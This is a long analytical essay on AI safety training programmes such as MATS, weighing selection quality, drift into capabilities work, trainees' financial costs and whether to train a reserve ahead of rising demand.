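With a correlation of 0.5, about the best MATS finds for its own applications, the lower acceptance rate raises the average fellow's quality by 0.51 standard deviations. If the average applicant got worse by more than that between 2022 and 2025, fellows got worse too. The average applicant probably did get worse, because early applicants had sought out an obscure field. When MATS widened its advertising in 2023 to Twitter and a popular video channel, Kidd said he expected average applicant quality to drop somewhat, although few applicants had yet come from those sources. If applicants learned to game the process well enough to halve the correlation, the gain from greater selectivity would disappear.

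Habryka said that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, since more competition means more reason to game the process, and that a rising rate would have been evidence against it. MATS made offers to 5.5% of applicants for summer 2026. By that standard, the pressure to game the process eased slightly from the earlier round, provided MATS counted both rounds the same way.

This mechanism gives little support to cutting places at selective programmes, because if the same number of people compete for fewer places, each has more reason to game the process. Recruiting less at the introductory stage would reduce the pressure, as would selection methods that are hard to rehearse, such as supervised tests or a trial period with a mentor.

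### Have MATS participants got worse?

Habryka and Kidd disagreed about the results as well as the method. Habryka wrote that the median MATS participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half of the participants couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He allowed that recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than their predecessors, but considered them worse contributors to the field.

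Kidd rejected the claim about half of participants, citing his own experience. He said that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, had consistently risen, though he had no charts ready. Placement is a poor guide to quality because it also depends on how many jobs exist and what employers want. The coding test is more objective, but it measures coding skill, which Habryka had already granted.

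Habryka suspected that mentor ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly want machine learning skill, and he asked whether anyone had tracked the ratings each mentor gave over time. Kidd did not provide that breakdown, but agreed that Habryka's explanation was "basically correct". More mentors now care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out experiments, which Kidd considers an improvement. Technical skill may therefore have risen, as Kidd says, while strategic understanding fell, as Habryka says.

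Simon Lermen's account falls somewhere between theirs. He took part in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts and guesses that quality went down slightly. He found more people in the fourth who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. In the eighth, he met people who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, although he believes most of the cohort was very concerned about it. When he polled that cohort, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In both cohorts, he says, people deeply preoccupied with that risk were the exception.

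His memory of the fourth cohort suggests a wider spread of ability, and a commenter on Lermen's post argued that this could matter more than the average. Early fellows, chosen for their interest in an obscure subject, may have been weaker on average but included more outstanding people. As an invented example, suppose the early group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, and the later group an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. About 1.05% of the early group would score above 3, against 0.35% of the later group, so the later programme would have to be three times as large to produce the same number of such people. Mentor ratings could therefore rise while a cohort of fixed size produced fewer exceptional researchers.

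A comment on Kidd's post gives a more innocent explanation for the change. When MATS began, many people had been interested in AI safety for years but had nowhere to train. The early cohorts admitted them, so later cohorts have had to draw on people who encountered the subject more recently. If so, the share of fellows with long experience would have fallen even if MATS had selected applicants perfectly.

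Almost all of Lermen's remedies concern selection and teaching. He wants MATS to state plainly that AI could kill everyone, to deter people who want a line on their CV. He would also test applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why a system trained through rewards might come to seek power. A commenter replied that such questions are easy to prepare for, and that people can build good tools for safety research without believing in existential risk. The same commenter later moved closer to Lermen's view, arguing that mentors tend to pick whoever will finish the current project, so MATS might need to look for long-term commitment itself. MATS receives about 18 applications for each place, so it may be able to do that without giving up much technical skill.

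### Easier problems and more capable AI

Even an able, well-taught graduate can end up doing useless or harmful work. A commenter, Jeremy, argued that advocates overrate the multiplier effect because recruits so often drift from important problems to easier, unimportant ones. He accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd said this referred to two mentors, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He added that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision. Jeremy then described his comment as low-effort criticism and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. He still maintained that the field chooses its problems badly and that MATS should do better.

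Three-month training programmes may encourage fellows to choose easy problems. A MATS mentor who viewed a recent display of fellows' projects thought a large majority were shallow. The mentor observed that fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show, even when the mentor would prefer them to spend the time thinking. For a recent cohort, the mentor deliberately chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without producing much.

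A programme can reverse such drift if it notices it. A commenter on Lermen's post recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in the fifth MATS cohort were on the internal workings of AI models, and thought this concentration was dangerous. MATS later moved away from it. Since mentors largely determine what fellows work on, the choice of mentors affects this problem more than the number of fellows does.

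Work that makes AI more capable is a more serious concern, because critics think it brings the danger closer. Between 2018 and 2020, one commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, recruit at workshops called AIRCS. The recruiter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, that person quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025. The recruiter calls this "paradoxical impact". Recruiters spend a few hours with people who then work for decades, so they have little idea what those people will do and almost no control over it. The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, and one case doesn't show how common this outcome is.

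Kidd answered with figures for MATS. He had first said that 27% of alumni worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, which alarmed the recruiter. He then corrected himself, saying that 27% of the alumni who work in AI safety do so at for-profit companies of any kind. Since about 80% of alumni work in AI safety, that group is about 22% of all alumni. Kidd estimates that only about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs. Among the 446 alumni MATS had before summer 2026, those shares would mean about 98 people doing safety work at for-profit companies and about 9 working on capabilities at frontier labs.

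On those figures, MATS has 40 alumni in safety for each one in capabilities. In 2023 Kidd estimated that an additional median MATS fellow working on safety is worth five to ten median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do unimportant work such as image generation. That comparison is too generous to MATS, since a fellow who joins a frontier lab is unlikely to be a median capabilities researcher. But even if such a fellow did ten times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, 80 people in safety would do four times as much good as two in capabilities would do harm.

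The calculation changes for someone who regards safety work at AI companies as harmful. Habryka thinks safety researchers at the frontier labs have come under pressure to understate the risks, and that this has greatly set back public understanding of them. If all 22% of alumni at for-profit companies are counted as doing harm, 58% of alumni do good and 24% do harm. The programme then does net harm if each person in the second group does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as each person in the first does good. Many of those companies are not frontier labs, so this is an extreme version of the view. Still, the disagreement over drift depends much more on what people think of company safety teams than on how many graduates openly join capabilities teams.

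Another sceptic asked why scarce charitable money should go to recruiting and training staff for extremely rich companies. This objection holds even if the work is useful, and it would justify asking the companies to pay.

Fewer places would reduce useful and harmful outcomes in about the same proportion, so drift is a reason to shrink the intake only if the programme does more harm than good overall. Otherwise it is a reason to select people for their motives. The 2023 reply lists several ways MATS did this, including paying well below an industry internship and asking application questions that required serious thought about AI safety. A commenter on Lermen's post argued that motivation deserves particular attention in early-career training because programmes cannot hold graduates to account afterwards. Kidd accepts that growth will lead some people into counterproductive work, and that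 employers who seem respectable now may not later, as happened with OpenAI.

### Smaller gains from each added researcher

The remaining objection is that a larger intake may bring diminishing returns, even if it does no harm. Staff at Kairos wrote in April 2026 that the field now gains less from additional researchers unless they are in about the top tenth. Kairos helps run the residency for generalists, so it has an interest in steering people away from research. But falling returns are plausible in any growing field, because the best candidates and most promising projects tend to come first and each experienced researcher can supervise only a limited number of people.

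Falling returns and displacement can together make a fellowship place not worth its cost, even when neither would alone. If a field's output grows with the square root of its number of equally able researchers, doubling the number raises output by 41%, and one more researcher adds half as much as the average one. Under the invented figures used earlier, an $80,000 place would then have an expected gain of $150,000 if the post would otherwise not exist. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone half as good, the gain would be $75,000, slightly less than the cost.

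People in the field disagree about whether returns have fallen that far. A commenter on Lermen's post says most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, which would make competent help valuable. Others reply that this has been true for years, and that ideas likely to solve alignment are scarce. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd lists research areas he thinks could absorb many more people, including methods for controlling untrustworthy AI and for supervising AI on tasks that humans find hard to check. He adds that if ideas are the constraint, the field should look for them among the many clever people outside it.

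Even if only the top tenth of applicants would add much, admitting fewer people would miss some of them, because programmes can't identify them in advance. Suppose 1,000 people apply and application scores correlate 0.5 with ability. A programme that admits the 100 highest scorers gets about 32 of the 100 ablest applicants, and one that admits 200 gets about 52. The second hundred places therefore yield about one of the ablest applicants for every five places, compared with one for every three in the first hundred. Whether that decline justifies cutting the second hundred depends on how much each exceptional researcher is worth. If the correlation were 0.7, the first hundred places alone would capture nearly half of the ablest applicants, almost as many as 200 places do at 0.5.

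## What trainees pay when no job follows

A programme that doubles its places to find more exceptional people also admits many who are not exceptional. Employers gain from the larger pool of candidates and lose little by rejecting most of them. Those rejected lose earnings, start another career later, and may have moved city and spent months on applications. The formula for the value of a training place included what the programme and the mentor spend, but left out what the fellow gives up.

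### One graduate's year

Suppose a graduate who could earn $70,000 in an ordinary job spends a year on free courses, applications and one fellowship, MATS. The autumn 2026 round runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and pays $5,000 a month, or about $11,000 in total. If housing and meals are worth another $5,000, the year costs the graduate about $54,000.

Suppose also that an AI safety job would be worth $50,000 a year more to the graduate than the ordinary job for three years, counting pay and how much the graduate values the work. Getting the job is then worth $150,000, and the year is worthwhile if the chance of getting it is above 36%. Apart from the stipend and dates, these figures are invented. The 36% threshold also depends on the graduate having no chance of the job without the year and being able to return to ordinary work at the same pay.

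The odds of getting a job that would make a fellowship worthwhile can be much higher or much lower for the field than for the graduate, depending on who else would have taken the job. For the field, the table uses the invented figures from earlier, in which a fellowship place costs $80,000 and a fellow who enters the field does work worth $1.5 million.

| Whose costs and gains count | Chance of a job at which the year breaks even |
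|---|---|
| The graduate | 36% |
| The graduate, if they keep a paid job until the fellowship starts | 10% |
| An established professional earning $150,000 | 89% |
| The field, if the alternative hire is half as good | 11% |
| The field and the graduate together, with the same alternative hire | 18% |
| The field, if the alternative hire is 90% as good | 53% |

If the person hired instead would be half as good as the graduate, the training year is worthwhile for the field but not for the graduate when the graduate's chance of a job is between 11% and 36%. There are four or five fellowship graduates for each opening they could win, so the average fellow's chance is 20 to 25%, within that range. MATS fellows have a chance well above 36% if the programme's own placement figures are roughly right.

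The combined figure of 18% leaves out the graduate's $150,000 gain from the job, because the runner-up loses a job worth about as much.

A graduate's financial outcome depends most on when they stop earning. Someone who leaves paid work for the fellowship and three months of job-hunting afterwards gives up about $31,000 in pay and gets $16,000 back. Even a 10% chance of getting a job is enough to justify that net loss of about $15,000.

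Applying costs trainees much less than lost salary does. One applicant's log, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), records 22 hours spent on one unsuccessful MATS application. The general form took 4 hours, questions for particular mentors took 13, a coding test took 2 and a work test took 3. At a salary of $70,000 a year, those 22 hours are worth about $740. The applicant recommends putting effort into the general form because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused.

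Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, argues in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that low acceptance rates put people off too easily. It notes that an applicant's own chance may be higher than the average, and it counts what a person learns from a rejection as a benefit. Pivotal estimates that most people need two to four hours to apply. If an applicant's time is valued at $70,000 a year and their chance is 3.5%, four hours are well spent if the place is worth more than about $3,800 to them. Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants, but the arithmetic supports its case for applying. Leaving a job before an offer arrives is a separate decision that costs much more.

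### Career changers with more to lose

The 2026 interview study gives the most detail on what experienced professionals give up to change career. Its 25 interviewees were 18 career changers, who had 15 years of experience on average, and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. The interviewers grouped the responses by theme, mostly by hand.

The study's interviewers found most of the professionals through outreach that followed their earlier article, which argued that the routes into the field were unreliable for people outside research. People who had moved into the field easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers had also been paying for their own move into the field, and they did not separate professionals who had succeeded from those still trying. The study therefore helps identify the costs, but it can't show how common they are.

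Thirteen people described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had put hundreds of hours into courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven eventually felt unable to keep investing in the move. Three got a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship.

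Employers had complaints too. A recruiter said some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, and one organisation found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. Some rejections that felt arbitrary to candidates may therefore have been correct.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls it "a bit unreasonable" to ask someone with an established career to quit and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no secure job afterwards. The 89% in the table suggests the same. Such a person would need a near-certain job, a much larger stipend or a way to try the work without resigning.

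### Working without pay

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a less drastic route. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 and then started volunteering for two AI safety organisations. She redesigned an events page for one and rebranded and rebuilt the other's website. She also took courses, got career advice and attended a conference, while treating her paid work "like a side project". After six months she had promising leads but no paid contract.

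Marais worries that organisations can take advantage of people who must work for free to get hired and feel they should sacrifice for the cause. A commenter on her post asked whether the field was choosing people who can withstand long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. The commenter's mentor was leaving because she needed an income. Marais replied that selecting for people who can withstand uncertainty might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors. That may be right for founders, but savings are a poor predictor of whether someone can run an office or design a website.

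Pauliina, another newcomer, recommends unpaid work to some people programmes reject. Pauliina began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. Pauliina then wrote *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, which advises readers to pick the risk they most want to reduce, find out who is working on the best responses to it, and offer those people specific help for free. The advice is for people who expect transformative AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have a sufficient financial safety net. Pauliina had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging.

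Commenters made the financial condition stricter. One defined a safety net as at least six months more savings than a person plans to use, and preferably a year more, and advised against trying this as a first job. Another thought anyone with dependants, or without family or state support, should concentrate on earning money. Others suggested using evenings and weekends, or four to eight hours a week alongside a job.

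Pauliina assumes that a good volunteer is more likely to get hired or funded than someone who only applies, but gives no figures. Without a stipend, the graduate in the example would need a 47% chance of a job to justify a full unpaid year. Volunteering a few hours a week costs far less and still lets an organisation see the person's work.

### What programmes could do for applicants

Some of the people urging newcomers to join AI safety also see a duty towards them. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* argues that because the field deliberately encourages people to leave careers and move cities, it is partly responsible for what happens to them. It cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample is small and self-selected, and it covers people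 already doing the work, whose problems may be very different from those of people who never found a job in the field.

Programmes could most easily meet that duty by publishing placement rates that applicants can use. BlueDot advertises that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months", but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no explanation of the method. The figure is also hard to compare with another, that one in seven of all the people BlueDot has reached now have AI safety roles. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, gives a figure of 90% only in recruitment posts. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives 70% in an appeal for donations, but it does include the numbers behind it, 58 of 83 alumni. To make a rate useful, a programme would need to report how many people finished, how many it traced, and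 how many had jobs rather than another fellowship.

Programmes can also state the odds of admission before people apply. Pivotal tells applicants that it accepts around 3% of them. It has also shortened its main form, which now takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. A commenter on Pauliina's post wanted organisations to say whether they would seriously consider someone who lacks the preferred qualifications. The commenter argued that encouraging such people to apply is misleading if their chance is below 1%.

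Rejection letters could give applicants the information that Pivotal counts as a benefit of applying. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, analyses letters from about 20 organisations. The author, who has received several such letters, found that almost all of them advised people to reapply and almost half recommended BlueDot. The BlueDot recommendation is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. The author would write differently to people who narrowly missed a place, people who need more training, people who applied for the wrong kind of work and people who are unlikely ever to fit.

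Some programmes already offer rejected applicants feedback or other opportunities. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. MATS sent one third-round applicant detailed comments on a work test, many of them written with a language model. Horizon, which prepares people for policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington at its own expense. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling applicants when they met the standard but the programme had no room, and letting those who narrowly missed a place skip the first stage of applying to other programmes.

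Most of these ideas aim to keep people in the field. An applicant with a poor chance may benefit more from a clear suggestion to stop, and may lose another year if programmes send everyone a letter telling them to reapply. Programmes can be wrong about individuals, but MATS thinks it can at least use application scores to identify people who are unlikely to succeed.

One commenter suggested putting Pauliina's encouraging advice in rejection letters, but another thought applicants would read it as an invitation to do for free what the organisation had just declined to fund.

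### Fewer places or better information

An informed adult may reasonably take a risk that looks bad in the table. If the graduate in the example values the job at $300,000 instead of $150,000, an 18% chance of getting it is enough. The 30% of surveyed MATS alumni who would have taken part without a stipend evidently valued something besides the money. A commenter on Pauliina's post, who reports working full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary, thinks that people who can afford to work for free should consider it.

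Training can also pay off in other jobs. If the year raises the graduate's pay outside AI safety by $5,000 a year for three years, the chance of getting an AI safety job needed to break even falls from 36% to 29%. If employers treat the year as a gap and pay $5,000 less, it rises to 42%. Programmes can therefore reduce what trainees lose when no safety job follows by teaching skills that other employers want. Machine learning experience of the kind ARENA offers probably helps more than familiarity with arguments about AI risk. There seem to be no published figures on what former fellows earn after leaving the field.

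Consent is weaker when people lack information or feel pressure to go ahead. One commenter on Pauliina's post had seen people made to feel uncommitted for not quitting their jobs or studies, even when quitting would have put their families in financial difficulty. Better placement figures would not remove that pressure, so recruiters would also have to tell people that keeping a job is a sensible choice.

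Cutting fellowship places would do little to help most of the people who lose time or money this way, because programmes never admit them. MATS turned away or wait-listed about 2,080 of its 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. If it had made half as many offers, about 60 more people would have gone through the application process without getting a stipend, housing or a mentor. A smaller intake would save applicants money only if it led them to stop trying sooner.

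Honest information does not prevent displacement, because even a well-informed newcomer has little reason to consider how joining the field reduces other candidates' chances. Fellows' costs therefore carry some weight in the case for a smaller intake. In the example, counting those costs raises the break-even chance of a job from 11% to 18%, so they justify closing places only where the chance falls between those figures.

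Paying fellows more is a better remedy for places with better odds of a job. If the chance is 25% and the alternative hire is half as good, the field gains $107,500 from the place, while the graduate loses $16,500 on average. A larger stipend could cover that loss and still leave the field with a large net gain. If the alternative hire is 90% as good, the field loses $42,500 even before counting the graduate's losses, and a larger stipend would only move more of the cost to donors.

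## Training a reserve for a later rise in demand

Some people defend a large intake because they expect demand for AI safety workers to rise faster than programmes can train them. Graduates who don't find an AI safety job this year would take other work, but they might still be useful to the field in two years, as a reserve that could move into it quickly when posts open.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* made this argument in March 2026, expecting much more money for AI safety soon from Anthropic's shareholders and from wider public concern about AI. The commenter argued that good people and projects would then be scarce, and that the programmes that produce them take time to set up. *we need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, such as programmes that recruit young people.

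The case for training a reserve depends on demand rising suddenly, because otherwise programmes could wait and train people once the rise began. Demand also has to rise while graduates are still able and willing to return to the field and employers still need people at their level.

### Donations from Anthropic's shareholders

The most often mentioned trigger for a rise in demand is now partly in place. In November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Almost all of that money goes to the company. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the shares, worth roughly $2 billion, so the offering itself gave potential donors little cash.

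More money could follow in 2027. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press article carried by KSL, reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares.

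These sums are far from certain. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Within a week of the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price, though the company was still worth a little over $1 trillion.

AI safety will also have to compete for the money. The charities preparing for it include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $112 million a year. At an assumed $200,000 per post, that would pay for 560 people, about half the field's 2025 headcount. But it is less than Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025. The founders would have to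 give the field several per cent of their pledge, or spend it much faster, to cause the kind of jump in demand that a reserve is meant to meet.

The money may also arrive gradually. Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) advised donors who share his outlook to give sooner, because Anthropic's staff might soon add billions to the same causes. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, staff had an early chance to sell in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which could gain or lose influence as these donors appear. If donations grow in stages over several years, programmes can grow with them, and the field has less need to train people far in advance.

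Demand could also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) describes asking roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them had asked Claude, which answered 10%, but this person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing funders of AI safety, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore reduce both the field's current budget and the donations it hopes for. People trained as a reserve could then be competing for jobs with newly unemployed researchers who have more experience.

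### Public alarm and new audits

Public concern about AI rose sharply after 9 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe how public attention surged over the following days and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Both write for the Center for AI Safety, which has long tried to draw attention to these risks.

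Public alarm about AI creates safety jobs only if somebody funds them. A worried person can apply to a fellowship in a few hours, while a funder and an employer may need months to agree on a new post and fill it. Alarm could therefore increase the number of graduates per opening before any new jobs reduce it.

Audits can turn concern about AI into jobs more directly. Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors both suggest that AI developers will face more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

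The number of jobs may be modest. If six developers each needed ten outside evaluators or auditors, they would create 60 jobs, or 16 to 18% of the openings the field probably has in a year. Many of those jobs would suit experienced people, since an auditor has to challenge a company's senior engineers and persuade a regulator. Legislators tend to give companies time to prepare before a new duty applies. A twelve-week programme could train junior auditors in that time, so this kind of demand is a weak reason to train them years ahead.

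### A national reserve for emergencies

An emergency would give much less notice. In November 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* described seven crises the United States could face within two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of a model to design biological agents. The institute concluded that most of the people who could help work outside the government. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a top-secret security clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year.

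The institute's most ambitious recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps. A government office would recruit specialists from companies, universities, non-profits and independent research, and arrange their clearances before any crisis. Members would keep their usual jobs and could serve for up to 130 days a year, with pay and employment protection like those of military reservists. They would also practise with government agencies, perhaps twice a year, at exercises held around AI conferences that many of them already attend. Former officials told the institute that civilian reserves often fail to coordinate, and the institute warns that members who have never practised together may not know who is in charge.

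The members' usual jobs would keep their technical skills current. The institute reasons that because AI changes so fast, the people working at the frontier know the most about it, and that a reserve would let the government use their expertise without paying for their continuous training. A fellowship graduate who has spent two years securing AI systems for a bank might be useful to such a corps, but one who has spent that time designing websites would not be much use. The proposal is therefore a reason to keep in touch with former fellows who do related work, but only a weak reason to train more beginners.

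The institute also describes ways its reserve could fail. Companies might refuse to release staff during a crisis, because their expertise would be especially valuable to the company then too. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get a clearance. People with shares in AI companies may face conflicts of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of government service. A reserve for the AI safety field usually wouldn't require clearances, but a former fellow with a good salary and a family might be just as hard to recall.

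### People who prepared before the jobs existed

Supporters of training ahead of demand can point to the years from about 2016 to 2021, when AI safety had few jobs. People who expected AI to become important still took relevant degrees, started research centres and ran the first courses. When language models began to draw wide attention in 2022, those people had the skills and reputations to hire and teach newcomers.

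Some of the careers Bergal collected fit this pattern. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He started safety research on the side in 2022 and founded Apollo Research after MATS in 2023. Neel Nanda spent a year on three AI safety internships. He thinks his research at the first was of little use and his work at the second had no great impact, but the year convinced him that he could have a career in the field. Anthropic then hired him, and he is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

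Bergal says she cherry-picked her examples to some extent, and they can't show how many people prepared in the same way and never found a use for it. Hobbhahn also stayed close to the subject through a doctorate, and Nanda through internships, unlike a fellow who leaves for unrelated work.

The numbers were also much smaller. The field had only about 400 people by 2022, so those years created fewer than 400 posts. More fellowship graduates than that probably now fail to find an AI safety job every year. The precedent suggests that a small group of well-prepared people can be very valuable when a field grows quickly, but it is little evidence on whether to keep thousands waiting.

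### A reserve of a hundred people

Suppose a programme trains a reserve of 100 people for twelve weeks each, which takes about 23 person-years. Each year, 30% of those who are still ready stop being ready, because their skills have become outdated or they no longer want to move. That leaves 70 people after one year and 49 after two.

Suppose demand jumps at that point and finding and training new people takes nine months. The 49 can start at once, so employers get about 37 person-years of work that they would otherwise wait for. If the chance of such a jump is 30%, the expected gain is 11 person-years, less than half the time spent on training.

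On these numbers, the reserve is worth having only if a year of work during the surge is worth at least twice as much as a year of the trainees' time beforehand. That is plausible in an emergency, but less so if the surge is a larger budget for ordinary research. If the two years are worth the same, the chance of a surge has to be above 63% to justify the reserve. Counting stipends and the mentors' time, which this calculation leaves out, would weaken the case for the reserve.

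The result changes if programmes cannot expand during a surge, which could happen if they lack mentors or staff, or if new programmes take a long time to build. The table compares the basic case with one in which replacements take two years to arrive.

| What happens during the surge | Reserve members who start work | Wait avoided | Person-years gained if the surge comes | Expected gain at a 30% chance |
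|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes expand at once | 49 | 9 months | 37 | 11 |
| Programmes expand slowly | 49 | 2 years | 98 | 29 |
| Programmes expand slowly, and employers can supervise only half the reserve | 24 or 25 | 2 years | 49 | 15 |

Training the reserve takes 23 person-years. The expected gain is larger than that only if programmes expand slowly and employers can still hire everyone in the reserve. If the chance of a surge in demand is 30% and employers hire all 49 people, the expected gain matches the training time when the reserve saves employers a wait of about 19 months.

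The expected gain also depends on how quickly people lose readiness. If 10% lose it each year, 81 are still ready after two years, and the expected gain in the basic case rises from 11 to 18 person-years. If half lose it each year, 25 are still ready and the gain falls to 6. Nobody seems to have measured this rate, but programmes could estimate it by asking former fellows each year whether they would still take an AI safety job and testing a sample of those who say yes.

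The field may also have a large reserve already. On the earlier estimates, roughly 1,200 to 1,600 fellowship graduates will look for a job in the field in 2026 without finding one. If the same number from the class of 2027 find no job, and 30% lose readiness each year, about 1,500 to 1,900 people from both classes would still be ready at the end of 2028. A field of 1,100 people that doubled in a single year would need about 1,200 new people.

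Employers would not want all of those people, since they or their competitors will already have rejected many of them. But unless the surge is enormous, a shortage of trained people is unlikely to limit the field's response. The reserve argument is therefore a reason to avoid losing existing graduates, but only a weak reason to train more.

Keeping the reserve ready could take little time. For a reserve of 100 people, two two-day exercises a year would take about three person-years over two years. If the exercises cut the share of people lost each year from 30% to 20%, 64 people would remain after two years instead of 49, and the expected gain would rise by slightly more than three person-years. The exercises would therefore gain about as much time as they take even if programmes could expand at once, and much more if they could not.

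### Skill loss, supervision and the speed of training

Which skills and knowledge a former fellow loses depends on their next job. A software engineer will probably keep coding well but may lose track of which safety problems researchers consider important. A mentor's reference also becomes less useful as the mentor's memory fades and the field's methods change. Short refresher courses could restore much of the missing knowledge, but they would help less if the person has stopped programming or come to depend on a higher salary.

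The strongest evidence against keeping a large reserve is how quickly beginners become useful. Bergal reports that many people, even some university students, do useful work less than a year after first getting involved. Another commenter says the same of some high-school students. One of Bergal's examples, Max Nadeau, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research before he helped teach it. Teaching there led to an internship at Redwood, and he now makes grants for technical AI safety research at Coefficient Giving.

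Bergal gives these short times as a reason to fund recruitment and training even if transformative AI is very close. They support training people for existing posts but weaken the case for training a reserve, because a field that can make a beginner useful within a year can respond to most surges in demand after they start. However, Bergal gives no average, and fast starters are easier to remember than slow ones, so the examples may not be typical. Nadeau had also learned practical machine learning at college before he went to Redwood.

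The number of experienced staff may limit how many people the field can take in when demand rises, however many have been trained. Suppose one in five of the field's 1,100 staff could supervise two newcomers each. The field could then take in 440 people during a surge, whether they came from the reserve or from a new course. Doubling the field would require 1,100 newcomers, and 660 of them would lack proper supervision.

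A reserve helps in that situation only if its members need less supervision than beginners. If former fellows needed half as much, the same staff could supervise 880 of them. Mentors would already have spent time on them during the fellowship, when demand was lower and mentors' time was perhaps less valuable. But this benefit shrinks as skills fade, and it disappears if a returning fellow has to relearn the work. A programme building a reserve should therefore prefer people who can soon work with little help, though they are also the most likely to get a job immediately and never join the reserve.

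The field could prepare for a surge in demand by keeping programmes ready to grow instead of keeping individuals ready to return. Programmes already turn away most applicants, so beginners would not be hard to find. The field would need an agreed plan for taking more of them, with mentors and funders already committed. If such a plan cut the time needed to train new staff from nine months to six, the expected gain from the reserve of 100 would fall from 11 to about 7 person-years.

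### Whether AI will do the junior work first

A reserve of junior researchers is useless if AI can do their work by the time demand rises. In March 2026, a commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 and already favored putting less effort into the earliest stages of training.

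Another commenter replied that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, and that they contribute mainly by helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the risk. The commenter also doubted that recruits need five years of experience to contribute to research, because recruitment attracts very able people who will use AI to improve their own abilities.

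The first commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. But they predicted that newcomers who can't help with research would still struggle, because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. They also thought that an AI agent could soon replace people with too little knowledge of AI safety, even in the job of managing other AI agents. Fellowships rely on mentors, who give their time partly in exchange for a fellow's help. If an AI agent helps more than a fellow does, some mentors may stop taking fellows well before AI can replace experienced researchers.

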